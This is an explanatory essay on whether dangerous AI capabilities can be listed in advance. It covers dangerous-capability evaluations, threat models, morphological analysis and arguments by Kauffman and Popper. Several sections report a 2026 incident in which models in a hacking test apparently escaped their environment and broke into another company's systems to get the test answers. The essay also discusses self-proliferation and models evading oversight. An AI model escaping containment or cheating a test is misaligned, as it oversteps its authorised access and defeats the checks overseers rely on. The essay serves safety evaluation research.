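# Whether Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Listed in Advance or Must Be Discovered

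## What it means to list a dangerous capability in advance

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability that, alone or combined with others, would let an AI model or a person using it cause severe harm. Examples include breaking into computer networks and helping a novice make a biological weapon. General-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and software agents, acquire their skills in training, and their developers do not choose those skills one by one. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a developer could unintentionally produce a model skilled in deception or weapons design. Companies and government institutes therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities and base release decisions partly on the results.

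People can only design a test for an ability they have thought of. Someone had to think of biology before writing the biology questions, and of network intrusion before building a practice network for the model to attack. A model can therefore pass every test and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought of. How much this matters depends on whether people can list the dangerous abilities, and the dangerous combinations of abilities, before any of them appears.

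Current practice relies heavily on risks that people have already thought of. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how developers "prespecify" the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk and then check whether a new model has any of them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) by the kind of risk each one covers. It classes 170 of them, or 81%, as covering known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 test for new instances of a risk that people already understand, five cover problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, and two test for harms that nobody had foreseen.

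Those figures probably overstate the imbalance somewhat. The 210 benchmarks include many tests of bias and offensive language, which have little to do with catastrophe, and a benchmark is almost by definition a fixed set of questions. Open-ended searching is more common in red-teaming, where people or automated systems attack a model to see what goes wrong. Still, Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly described their own blind spots, so readers of the scores usually have to guess what the testers left out.

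### Capability, propensity and harm

A capability is something a model can do when people prompt, tune and equip it well, whether or not it normally does it. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to write out its reasoning step by step could significantly improve its performance without changing the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Testers observe performance and infer competence. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) concluded that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.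 This includes capabilities that everyone has already listed.

A capability is dangerous because of its place on a path to severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, adds that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm." The guide cites two biology results that show why this condition matters. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people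 completed the multi-stage work. Writing the protocol had become easier, but people apparently still lacked the skill to carry it out. The same model might remove a different obstacle for a trained virologist with a laboratory, so the danger depends on the user as well as the model.

A threat model describes such a path step by step, showing how an actor, or a model acting by itself, could turn capabilities into a particular harm. Developers usually build threat models with specialists in the relevant field, who try to identify the bottlenecks, the steps that stop people today. A dangerous-capability evaluation then tests whether a model has a particular dangerous capability, and how strongly. If the specialists believe that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, the testers measure whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. Omissions at one stage carry over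 to the next, so if the specialists miss a route to harm, they will not look for its bottlenecks, and the testers will not test whether a model can help overcome them.

Capability, what a model can do, is easy to confuse with propensity, what it tends to do. A model may know how to write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, but refuse every request for one. Another may try to deceive its users but do it badly. Test scores often mix the two properties. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and found that models with comparable hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted a persistent attacker. Ranking those models by refusals alone would have reflected their propensity to refuse rather than their hazardous knowledge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose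 AI requires providers to examine propensities as a source of risk in addition to capabilities, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

According to Jin and colleagues, a dangerous capability is a potential for harm, and whether it leads to actual harm also depends on where someone deploys the model, what the user intends, and which filters screen the output before it reaches the user. A model can therefore have a dangerous capability for a long time without causing an incident, so a year without incidents is weak evidence that a list of dangerous capabilities was complete.

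Coverage is the share of the real hazards that a set of tests would detect. If $H$ is the set of real hazards and $D$ is the part of it that the tests would detect, coverage is $|D|/|H|$. Nobody knows $H$, so a developer that has run all forty of its planned tests might have coverage of 90% or 10%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar gap between the capabilities relevant to a situation and those that testers have adequately assessed, and cautions that this gap is a concept and "not a measurable inventory of everything unknown." An unmeasured gap does not prove that a hidden danger exists, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

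### The list of 2023

The natural starting point for any discussion of lists is the one in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and research institutes, and they named nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offense
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
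- AI development
- situational awareness, which covers a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell testing from real use
- self-proliferation, which covers breaking out of its environment, earning money and running further AI systems

Most of the listed capabilities are useful for attacking or influencing people. Situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, to evade oversight. The list omits generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although the paper notes that these could matter too. The paper calls the list non-exhaustive. Its items were chosen by expert judgement, not by enumeration in the strict sense, which means writing down possible hazards by a systematic procedure before anyone has observed them. The alternative to enumeration is discovery, which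 means finding a hazard by watching a model, in testing or in use, without having named it first.

How the nine capabilities combine matters more here than the individual entries. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The profile is the model's whole set of abilities, so a model that plans well over long periods and persuades people well may be more dangerous than one that excels at either alone. The model need not have every ability the harm requires, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one.

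This makes the task of listing much larger. Nine capabilities give 36 pairs, 84 triples and, in all, 502 combinations of two or more, without counting differences in how strong each ability is or the ordinary skills that the authors omitted. They left it to further research to determine which combinations would be most dangerous. Much of the testing that followed examined the listed capabilities separately. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI agents, criticises earlier evaluations for measuring isolated capabilities in scenarios that researchers had designed, and cites as an example a 2024 round of tests on Google's Gemini models in five risk domains. The company safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set thresholds for named capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

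Shevlane and colleagues also listed "unknown threat models" among the weaknesses of model evaluation. They wrote that people will have trouble anticipating every plausible route to extreme harm, especially when a highly capable model can devise routes of its own.

### Four levels of detail

Whether someone listed a hazard in advance depends on how detailed the listing has to be. There are at least four levels of detail, and cyberattack illustrates all of them.

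| Level | What an entry gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The damage | An AI-driven cyberattack does serious damage |
| Route | The threat model: who acts, and through which steps | A model gets out of a test environment and attacks an outside company |
| Single capability | One skill | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in software |
| Exact combination | The particular skills, tools and circumstances that occur together | The model joins flaws in two companies' systems into one attack, with its refusals turned down, in order to cheat on a test |

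In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers.

The 2023 list clearly covered the harm in this incident, since its first entry was cyber-offense. It also covered individual capabilities, including discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities and, under self-proliferation, breaking out of a local environment. Developers knew to look for these skills, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill when the incident occurred. The route was only partly anticipated. In a passage on the hazards of testing, Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. That is close to what happened, but they did not warn about a model raiding another company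 for an answer key. No entry on the list described the exact combination of skills, lowered safeguards and motive that occurred.

It would be unfair to expect every entry to reach the last level in full detail. No list could have included the specific software flaw that the models used, because someone would have had to discover the flaw to write it down. An entry should be detailed enough for its purpose. A government deciding whether to spend money on cyber defence may need to know only the harm. Someone designing a test needs to know the capability and usually the route, and someone building a secure test environment needs some idea of which abilities a model might combine to defeat it.

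### Hits, near misses and misses

When a hazard does appear, one can compare it with what people had written down beforehand. There are three possible outcomes:

1. Listed, and expected about when it came.
2. Listed, but mistimed or underrated.
3. Not listed.

Suppose a panel had predicted in 2023 that models would find unknown software flaws by about 2026, and they did. The panel would have successfully listed the capability in advance. If it had given the date as 2040, or described the ability as a curiosity, the entry would have done little good, since nobody would have prepared in time. A list can also omit a hazard altogether. Better forecasting or closer tracking of progress might fix a wrong date, but a missing hazard calls for a better way of generating entries, or for more searching without a list.

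Yu and colleagues use a related scheme, the Rumsfeld matrix, which risk managers use to sort risks into known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. The matrix describes what people are aware of and understand at a given moment, whereas the three outcomes are judged after the event. That judgement depends on the level of detail. For example, the Hugging Face intrusion counts as listed if one goes by the harm, but not if one goes by the exact combination. A claim that "experts saw it coming" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the level of detail.

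Vague entries are the biggest problem in judging whether a list predicted an incident. The 2023 entry for persuasion includes convincing people to do things they would not otherwise do, which would fit a fraud, a cult, a rigged election or a successful advertisement. A list with the single entry "AI causes harm" would match every harmful incident but give testers nothing specific to test. If an entry would match nine incidents in ten regardless of what its writer knew, a match is almost no evidence of foresight. The person doing the matching also knows what happened and can read a broad phrase generously. Even when entries are specific, a very long list is bound to match something, so a fair count has to include the entries that never came true.

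A stricter standard is whether someone could have used the entry, before the event, to design a test that would have revealed the capability. This takes about the level of detail in the CSIS guide, which recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome and its threshold, the actor and the actor's existing resources, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Because an entry this detailed could turn out to be wrong, a correct one is informative.

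People can take one of three positions on whether dangerous capabilities can be listed in advance. The first is that a systematic procedure can list the capabilities and their combinations. The best-known candidate is morphological analysis, which splits a problem into parameters and examines every combination of their values. The second position is that any list will always miss new combinations, because models, tools and uses keep adding elements that its writers did not have. The third is that people could write a full list but could never test all of it, because there would be far more combinations than anyone could test.

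## The case that dangerous capabilities can be listed in advance

Two main arguments support the view that people can list dangerous capabilities in advance. One starts with severe harms and works backward to the abilities that would help cause them. The other starts with known elements, such as capabilities, tools and users, and combines them in every possible way. Neither requires predicting what a particular model will do.

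### Working backward from harms

A general-purpose model has a practically unlimited number of uses, but severe harms are much less varied, because each has to overwhelm some system that many people depend on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) groups society-wide risks under six headings: the social fabric, the economy, critical infrastructure, governance, the environment and public health. According to the backward argument, each severe harm also requires certain steps, so anyone who knows those steps can work out which capabilities would help with them, without imagining every user, motive and pretext.

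Engineers have reasoned like this for decades. Probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo programme, is a method for estimating the likelihood and severity of accidents in a complex system. Nuclear analysts, for example, identify the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. One of their tools is the fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted outcome and branches back to its possible causes. Wisakanto and colleagues apply the same "backward chaining" to AI. In their example, mass manipulation of society requires advanced psychological modelling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Testers can look for those abilities without foreseeing every purpose a manipulator might have, such as winning an election or running a fraud.

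The logic is easier to see with letters. Suppose that a harm $H$ happens only if steps $A$ and $B$ both succeed, along with either $C$ or $D$:

$$H = A \land B \land (C \lor D)$$

The list of relevant capabilities then has four entries, one for each step. Every use of a model that ends in $H$ must pass through $A$ and $B$, however unusual the use. If people cannot do $A$ alone, and good tests show that the model cannot help them do it, then no route can lead to $H$, including routes nobody has imagined.

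Analysts can also attach probabilities to the steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the result is 0.001. Making any one step ten times less likely makes the harm ten times less likely. There is little history to calculate real values from, so assessors give rough bands, each covering about one order of magnitude.

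The argument depends on whether the steps are necessary. If the analysts missed a third alternative to $C$ and $D$, a model could fail the tests for both and still help cause the harm. If there is a way around $A$, the conclusion fails. Analysts can reduce the risk of such errors by describing the steps broadly, but broad steps are hard to test. For example, every network intrusion requires gaining access to the network, but testing for a specific skill, such as finding an unknown software flaw, is much easier, even though an intruder might use a stolen password instead. Backward reasoning is therefore most reliable for broad routes to harm and less reliable for the specific skills that testers measure.

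### Combining known elements

Backward reasoning also requires someone to name the harm first, whereas working forward from known elements could, in principle, reveal harms that nobody had thought of.

The best-developed way of doing this is morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky devised. In his Halley lecture, Zwicky (1948) described the aim as "a schematic perspective over all of the possible solutions" of a large problem. He accepted that nobody could pursue every solution in detail, but thought people would choose better after seeing the whole range. He credited the method with contributing to wartime work on jet engines.

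Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, sets out Zwicky's procedure along with a later addition, the cross-consistency assessment. In outline, it works as follows:

1. State the problem concisely and choose the parameters, meaning the features that could matter to it.
2. List the values that each parameter can take.
3. Form the morphological box, in which every cell combines one value from each parameter.
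4. Run the cross-consistency assessment: compare the values two at a time, and strike out every cell that contains a contradictory pair.
5. Examine the cells that survive.

Ritchey illustrates this with five forms of energy (kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal and nuclear), asking which form a process starts with, passes through and ends in. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. For example, a hydroelectric plant charging a battery turns kinetic energy into electrical and then chemical energy, and a combustion engine driving a flywheel turns chemical energy into thermal and then kinetic energy. People find this useful because going through all 125 combinations makes them consider conversions they would probably never have come up with by brainstorming.

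The fourth step keeps the work manageable. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey 2002) describes a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, a simplified part of which had six parameters and 2,304 cells. Giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicts giving some regions priority, so the analysts could discard every cell containing both policies without checking each one. Ritchey gives three reasons for ruling out a pair of values: they contradict each other logically, they are very unlikely to occur together in practice, or the combination is unacceptable on ethical or political grounds. He warns against using the last reason at the start, because analysts should find out what is possible before deciding what is desirable. This matters even more for hazards, since attackers may choose the options that the analysts find unacceptable.

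### A box of AI hazards

Here is a simple box for AI hazards, using the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The nine on the 2023 list | 9 |
| Tool access | None; web browsing; running code; control of accounts or equipment | 4 |
| Actor | Lone individual; organised group; state; the model itself | 4 |
| Target sector | Energy; finance; health; technology; government | 5 |
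| Scale | One organisation; one country; several countries | 3 |

The number of cells is the product of the numbers in the last column:

$$9 \times 4 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 = 2{,}160$$

The number of pairwise checks is much smaller. If parameter $i$ has $n_i$ values, comparing it with parameter $j$ takes $n_i n_j$ checks, and the total is

$$\sum_{i<j} n_i n_j = \frac{\left(\sum n_i\right)^2 - \sum n_i^2}{2} = \frac{25^2 - 147}{2} = 239$$

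A panel could make 239 judgements in a few days. Suppose it decides that self-proliferation is impossible for a model with no tools. That decision removes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells. If the panel also decides that a model with no tools cannot be the actor, that rules out 135 cells, 15 of which the first decision already removed. Together, the two decisions remove 180 cells and leave 1,980.

Both decisions might be wrong, however. A model that can only produce text might persuade a person to act for it. Each decision in pairwise checking covers many cells, which saves a lot of work but also means that one bad decision can exclude dozens of hazards. Someone using the method for safety should probably strike out only the pairs that are clearly impossible and keep those that are merely unlikely.

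A more basic limitation is that no cell in the box can contain two capabilities, because each cell holds one value from each parameter and capability is a single parameter. The box can describe a group using a persuasive model against the health sector, but not a group using a model that is good at both persuasion and long-term planning. This is a serious omission if, as Shevlane and colleagues expected, the worst dangers come from combinations of capabilities.

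The solution is to make each capability a separate parameter with the values "yes" and "no". The nine capabilities then have $2^9 = 512$ possible profiles, which combine with the 240 settings of tools, actor, sector and scale to give 122,880 cells. The number of pairwise checks rises only to 527. This version also covers harms from a mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that is good at reasoning and planning but bad at understanding side effects and following safety guidelines, so it competently carries out an unsafe plan. A list of strengths alone would miss this hazard, but this version includes it because each relevant ability can be marked "no".

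It is less clear whether pairwise checks would shrink the larger box enough. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reports that these checks can typically remove 90% or even 99% of the cells. Removing 99% would leave about 1,200 of the 122,880 cells. But the policy options in Ritchey's bomb-shelter study often excluded one another, whereas AI capabilities rarely do. For example, a model can be good at both planning and persuasion. A box made mostly of capabilities would probably have far fewer contradictions, leaving many more cells for people to examine.

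### Contradictions and dangers that need three elements

Three values can be impossible together even though every pair of them is possible. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that used morphological analysis to construct scenarios for advanced AI, came across such a case. It considered a world with these features:

- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one
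- there is no multilateral agreement on AI safety

Any two of these three can be true at once. For instance, an international consortium could be in front, with the American and Chinese developers close together behind it. The Centre assumed that this would require an agreement to coordinate development, so it ruled out all three being true together. It found this conflict by checking triplets as well as pairs.

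Missing a contradiction like this only leaves an impossible cell that wastes someone's time, but missing a danger is worse. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a case in which advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could together allow sophisticated attack planning that no subset of them would allow. An assessor who considered these elements only in pairs could reasonably judge each pair to be safe.

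Morphological analysis avoids this mistake if people use the pairwise checks only to find contradictions. No two of the three elements contradict each other, so the cell remains and someone examines it in the final step. The mistake returns if people also judge danger in pairs to save effort. Checking every set of three values in the 2,160-cell box would take 1,103 judgements, more than four times the number of pairwise checks and about half the number of cells, so it might be simpler to examine every cell.

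Wisakanto and colleagues accept this limit in their own method. Their workbook includes an optional matrix for recording how pairs of elements interact. For three or more elements, they recommend collecting threats that people already know about or can think up, instead of going through every combination. The list then depends on people's imagination again for the combinations that are hardest to imagine.

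### What the AI studies have listed

Several groups have applied these methods to AI, but most listed possible future states of the world, such as one in which AI progress is fast and countries are racing each other. These descriptions do not specify what a model can do in enough detail for anyone to design a test.

The largest of these boxes is in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), three researchers at the US National Intelligence University. It has 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, the number of leading developers, the main safety problem and the strength of international governance. The paper gives the total number of values as 47, but its table and formula contain 46. Multiplying the number of values in each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations.

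The researchers then surveyed AI specialists, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums about each value separately, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. On a scale of 0 to 100, the respondents gave the highest impact scores to these three:

- a sudden jump from human-level AI to superintelligence (88)
- an AI arms race (86)
- AI systems that seek influence (84)

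They thought it most likely that the United States or Europe would develop advanced AI first, giving this a likelihood score of 78. The sudden jump scored only 45. Kilian and colleagues then averaged the scores for pairs of values, kept 1,120 pairs and sorted them into four groups with a clustering algorithm. They used these groups to write four futures, ranging from slow, decentralised progress to a fast, centralised takeoff outside the West.

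This procedure scores a pair of conditions by averaging their individual scores, so it could not have discovered a dangerous combination. It would rate two conditions that are fairly harmless apart but disastrous together as fairly harmless. The survey is evidence of what the respondents feared in 2022, but the pair scores contain no information about interactions. Capability is only one of the 14 dimensions, and it has four broad values: low, moderate, an ecosystem of interacting AI systems, and general human-level AI. None of the dimensions distinguishes a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at biology.

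The Centre for Future Generations used a smaller box, with nine yes-or-no parameters and therefore 512 combinations. Its team chose the nine from an initial 25 because they mattered to policy and were as causally independent of each other as possible. The team discarded the inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. After consulting 20 outside experts, it published five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), ranging from a plateau in progress to a rapid takeoff, each with two endings.

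Only two of the nine parameters concern model capabilities. One is whether AI agents can reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps, and the other is whether they can speed up AI research at least threefold. A third parameter is whether safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, with a single answer covering cyberattacks, bioterrorism and political persuasion. The Centre also left out worlds in which powerful models are freely downloadable but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought other scenarios would be more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the number manageable, though it did not consider the omitted worlds unlikely. Leaving them out is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means the published set cannot be treated as complete. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, similarly condenses six uncertainties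 into five futures.

Wisakanto and colleagues' method comes closest to a list of dangerous capabilities. It divides the sources of AI risk into capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, and affordances, which are the tools, access and surroundings that let a system act. A fourth category covers the parts of society and nature that could suffer harm. Each category branches into groups, then specific aspects, clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. For each group or aspect, assessors imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms would become possible.

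| Work | What it combines or scans | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 dimensions of AI development and governance | Four futures |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no questions about the world | Five scenarios with ten endings |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Capabilities, knowledge, affordances and areas of impact | Hazards, with the capabilities behind them |

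Wisakanto and colleagues write that it is "impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm." They aim for broad coverage at the upper levels of their scheme and treat the individual hazards as examples, which assessors must add to for each system. They describe the whole exercise as sampling. Their workbook was still an early version in its first user tests, so there was no record yet of how many real hazards it would catch. The most detailed attempt at a systematic list therefore supports a modest claim that people may be able to list the broad kinds of capability that matter, but not every specific hazard.

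### Parameters that nobody thought of

The main objection to all of these methods is that a box can reveal surprising combinations of the values listed in it, but not a parameter its author didn't think of. Ritchey concedes that the method's output is no better than its input.

Proponents reply that a box is meant to be revised. Zwicky meant people to repeat his steps, and he expected that putting a solution into practice would generally require another morphological study. The AI boxes changed over time. An earlier description of the Kilian project, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, had 13 dimensions and 43 values, slightly fewer than the published version. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but added a long stand-off as a second possible ending after experts questioned this.

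The box is also easy to revise. If someone points out that its 2,160 cells ignore a model's safeguards, researchers can add a parameter with three values (full, weakened and removed). This triples the number of cells to 6,480 but requires only 75 more pairwise checks.

Ritchey adds that the procedure has built-in "garbage detection". People cannot decide whether two values are compatible until they agree on what each one means, so they soon notice vague definitions and incomplete ranges. Something like this happened in the Kilian survey, where some participants objected that several dimensions depended on each other and were not mutually exclusive. Unlike an informal list of worries, the finished table also records every judgement, so an outsider can see what the team considered and why they rejected it. Ritchey's group has given identical boxes to different teams and compared their answers,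 which shows where the judgements depend on who makes them.

These replies are good, but they do not fully answer the objection. Garbage detection works only on values already in the box. A missing parameter has no row in the table, so it never produces a contradiction, and a team can complete all 239 checks without any sign that something is absent. Someone has to notice the gap, and outside reviewers are likely to notice only what they already know about. Twenty experts will know more than four authors, but they may have read the same papers and have the same blind spots.

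A revision supports the case for listing only if people make it before an incident, because a reviewer spotted a gap or a definition failed when checked. The 2,160-cell box has a cell for a model that acts by itself and uses its hacking ability against a technology company, which fits the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 fairly well. It has no parameter for turned-down refusals or for the goal of cheating on a test. Adding both now would make the box describe the incident much better, but this would count as discovery because the additions came from the incident.

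## The case that new combinations escape any list

Someone can add a missing parameter to a morphological box, but another may always be missing, so revision might never produce a complete list. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has made this argument about the uses of physical objects, and the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre made a related one about new ideas. Some AI researchers hold a similar view of AI models, largely because models have surprised their developers.

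### The uses of a screwdriver

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that biologists can never specify in advance every state evolution could reach, because organisms keep acquiring new uses for old parts. Physicists can do this for the systems they study. For balls on a billiard table, the possible states are all the positions and momenta the balls could have. One of the paper's biological examples is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a steady depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them, leaving a sac that held both air and water. A complete account of lungs as breathing organs would not have included buoyancy.

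Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, make the same argument with everyday objects. It has roughly these steps:

1. The uses of a screwdriver have no definite number. People drive screws, open paint tins and scrape putty with one, and someone could tie it to a stick and spear a fish.
2. The uses have no natural order, so nobody can step from each one to the next, as in counting.
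3. No use follows logically from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that its corners can crack coconuts.
4. Some uses depend on things that do not exist yet. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265.
5. Therefore, no procedure can list all the uses in advance.

Kauffman calls the set of things one step away from what exists now the "adjacent possible". Swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once lungfish existed, and after swim bladders evolved, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Each step changes which steps can come next. Longo and colleagues conclude that "we do not even know what 'can' happen", let alone what will.

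Kauffman believes technology works the same way. In *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web* (2019), he tells the story of a man in Tokyo whose tiny apartment was full of books. The man realised he could copy them with his iPhone and sell the originals, and then that he could do the same for other families for a share of the proceeds. The phone made this business possible, but a description of the phone would not have included it.

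AI models also keep gaining new elements to combine. Adding a tenth capability to the 2023 list would double the number of possible profiles to 1,024, but nobody could examine the new profiles before thinking of that capability. New tools and purposes have the same effect. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a hacking test, a purpose that could arise only after developers began giving models such tests.

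### How strong the argument is

In *A third transition in science?* (2023), Kauffman and Roli describe their argument as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration." Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

The lack of a natural order among uses matters less than Kauffman and Roli suggest, because descriptions of uses can be put in alphabetical order. In principle, a computer could even generate every possible string of 200 letters and spaces, which would include a short description of every use that anyone will ever find and of every AI hazard. The list would be useless, because almost all of it would be gibberish and nobody could pick out the entries that mattered. Recognising the right entries is harder than generating them. A reader in 1265, for example, would not have understood the words "short an electrical connection". Kauffman and Roli refer to a story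 by Jorge Luis Borges about a library containing every possible book of 410 pages, where the meaning of a book depends on its reader.

*A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014) called the number of uses infinite, but Kauffman and Roli now call it indefinite and ask how anyone would know whether it was infinite. This is an improvement, because an infinite collection can be easy to list, as the whole numbers are by starting at 1 and repeatedly adding 1.

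Kauffman and Roli's most ambitious claim is that nobody can apply set theory, and therefore most of mathematics, to newly emerging uses. In set theory, two sets are identical if they have the same members. They argue that this rule fails because nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block. But the rule only defines what it means for two sets to be identical, and it can hold even if nobody can check. Mathematicians regularly work with sets that no procedure can list, such as the set of all computer programs that would run forever. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) uses rough sets to develop a formal theory of affordances, the actions an environment makes possible for someone. A rough set describes a collection by what definitely belongs to it and what might. The theory relates actors, objects and environments to each other, but someone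 still has to specify them, so it does not help with environments nobody has thought of.

Machines can list at least some unusual uses. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repurpose objects as tools, has a model propose six uses for a part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies. The model must also describe when each use would fail, and it must leave out uses too rare to matter in practice. Leaving them out makes sense for a benchmark but would be risky for a list of hazards, because a rare use might be the dangerous one.

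None of these objections refutes the fourth step, that uses depend on things that do not exist yet, and this step matters most for AI.

### Listing only the severe harms

The best reply to Kauffman is that people can handle a screwdriver safely without listing all its uses. An airline deciding whether to allow screwdrivers in the cabin needs to know that a passenger could stab someone with one, but not that one could prop up a sheet of plywood to keep rain off a painting, another of Kauffman and Roli's examples. The list of severely harmful uses could be short even if it is impossible to list every use. Kauffman's argument is about all uses, so his supporters need a further argument to show that the severely harmful ones are impossible to list too.

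This reply only partly handles the electrical example. Shorting a connection can start a fire or kill someone, so it arguably belongs in $S$, but nobody could have listed it in 1265. A medieval list could have included "starts a fire" and "kills the person holding it", but not the way a screwdriver would come to do either. Someone who tested screwdrivers for fire risk in 1265 would have found none.

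A change of context can also make a harmless use harmful. A company writing internal announcements and a propagandist writing disinformation can use the same ability to write persuasive copy. Anyone listing only the severe uses of an ability therefore has to foresee some of its contexts, which brings back part of Kauffman's problem.

Kauffman allows that listing is possible in some settings. He contrasts the real economy with "LegoWorld", where builders have a fixed set of legal moves, and he accepts that LegoWorld is algorithmic. The comparison with Lego fails for AI models working in cybersecurity, which is one of the areas where a complete list would be most valuable. Developers usually document the commands that a program accepts, and someone could in principle list every combination of them, but hackers look for ways to use software that its developers did not intend.

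### Predicting an invention

Karl Popper's argument is about knowledge. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that social scientists could discover laws of history and use them to forecast its course. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can scientifically predict how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

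An article in Mises Wire, an economics and politics magazine, calls the second premise the crucial one and explains why Popper believed it. If people could predict a future piece of knowledge, they would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that people will invent the wheel. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel, or at least the idea of it, so there is nothing left to predict. MacIntyre applied this argument only to inventions that depend on a radically new concept.

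The argument applies easily to AI. Some dangerous uses of models will depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, and nobody can list an idea before having it. The software flaw in the Hugging Face intrusion is a small example.

The logic is hard to fault, but it rules out less than it seems to, because people can still predict new combinations of familiar concepts. Someone who knows about wheels and horses can describe a horse-drawn cart before anybody builds one. Likewise, a panel that understands persuasion, hacking and long-term planning can describe a model that combines all three, even if no such model exists.

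People can also predict a result without knowing how someone will achieve it. A security analyst can confidently predict that models will find unknown software flaws, even if the analyst can't name any of them. Popper accepted predictions about what would happen under given conditions, and objected only to predicting developments that depend on the growth of knowledge.

Predictions of this kind can even be specific enough to test. A tester can give a model a program and see whether it breaks in. The tester has to recognise success but does not have to foresee the method. A tester can also measure whether a model changes people's minds, even by a technique nobody has seen before. MacIntyre's argument is therefore a bigger problem for tests of particular methods than for tests of results.

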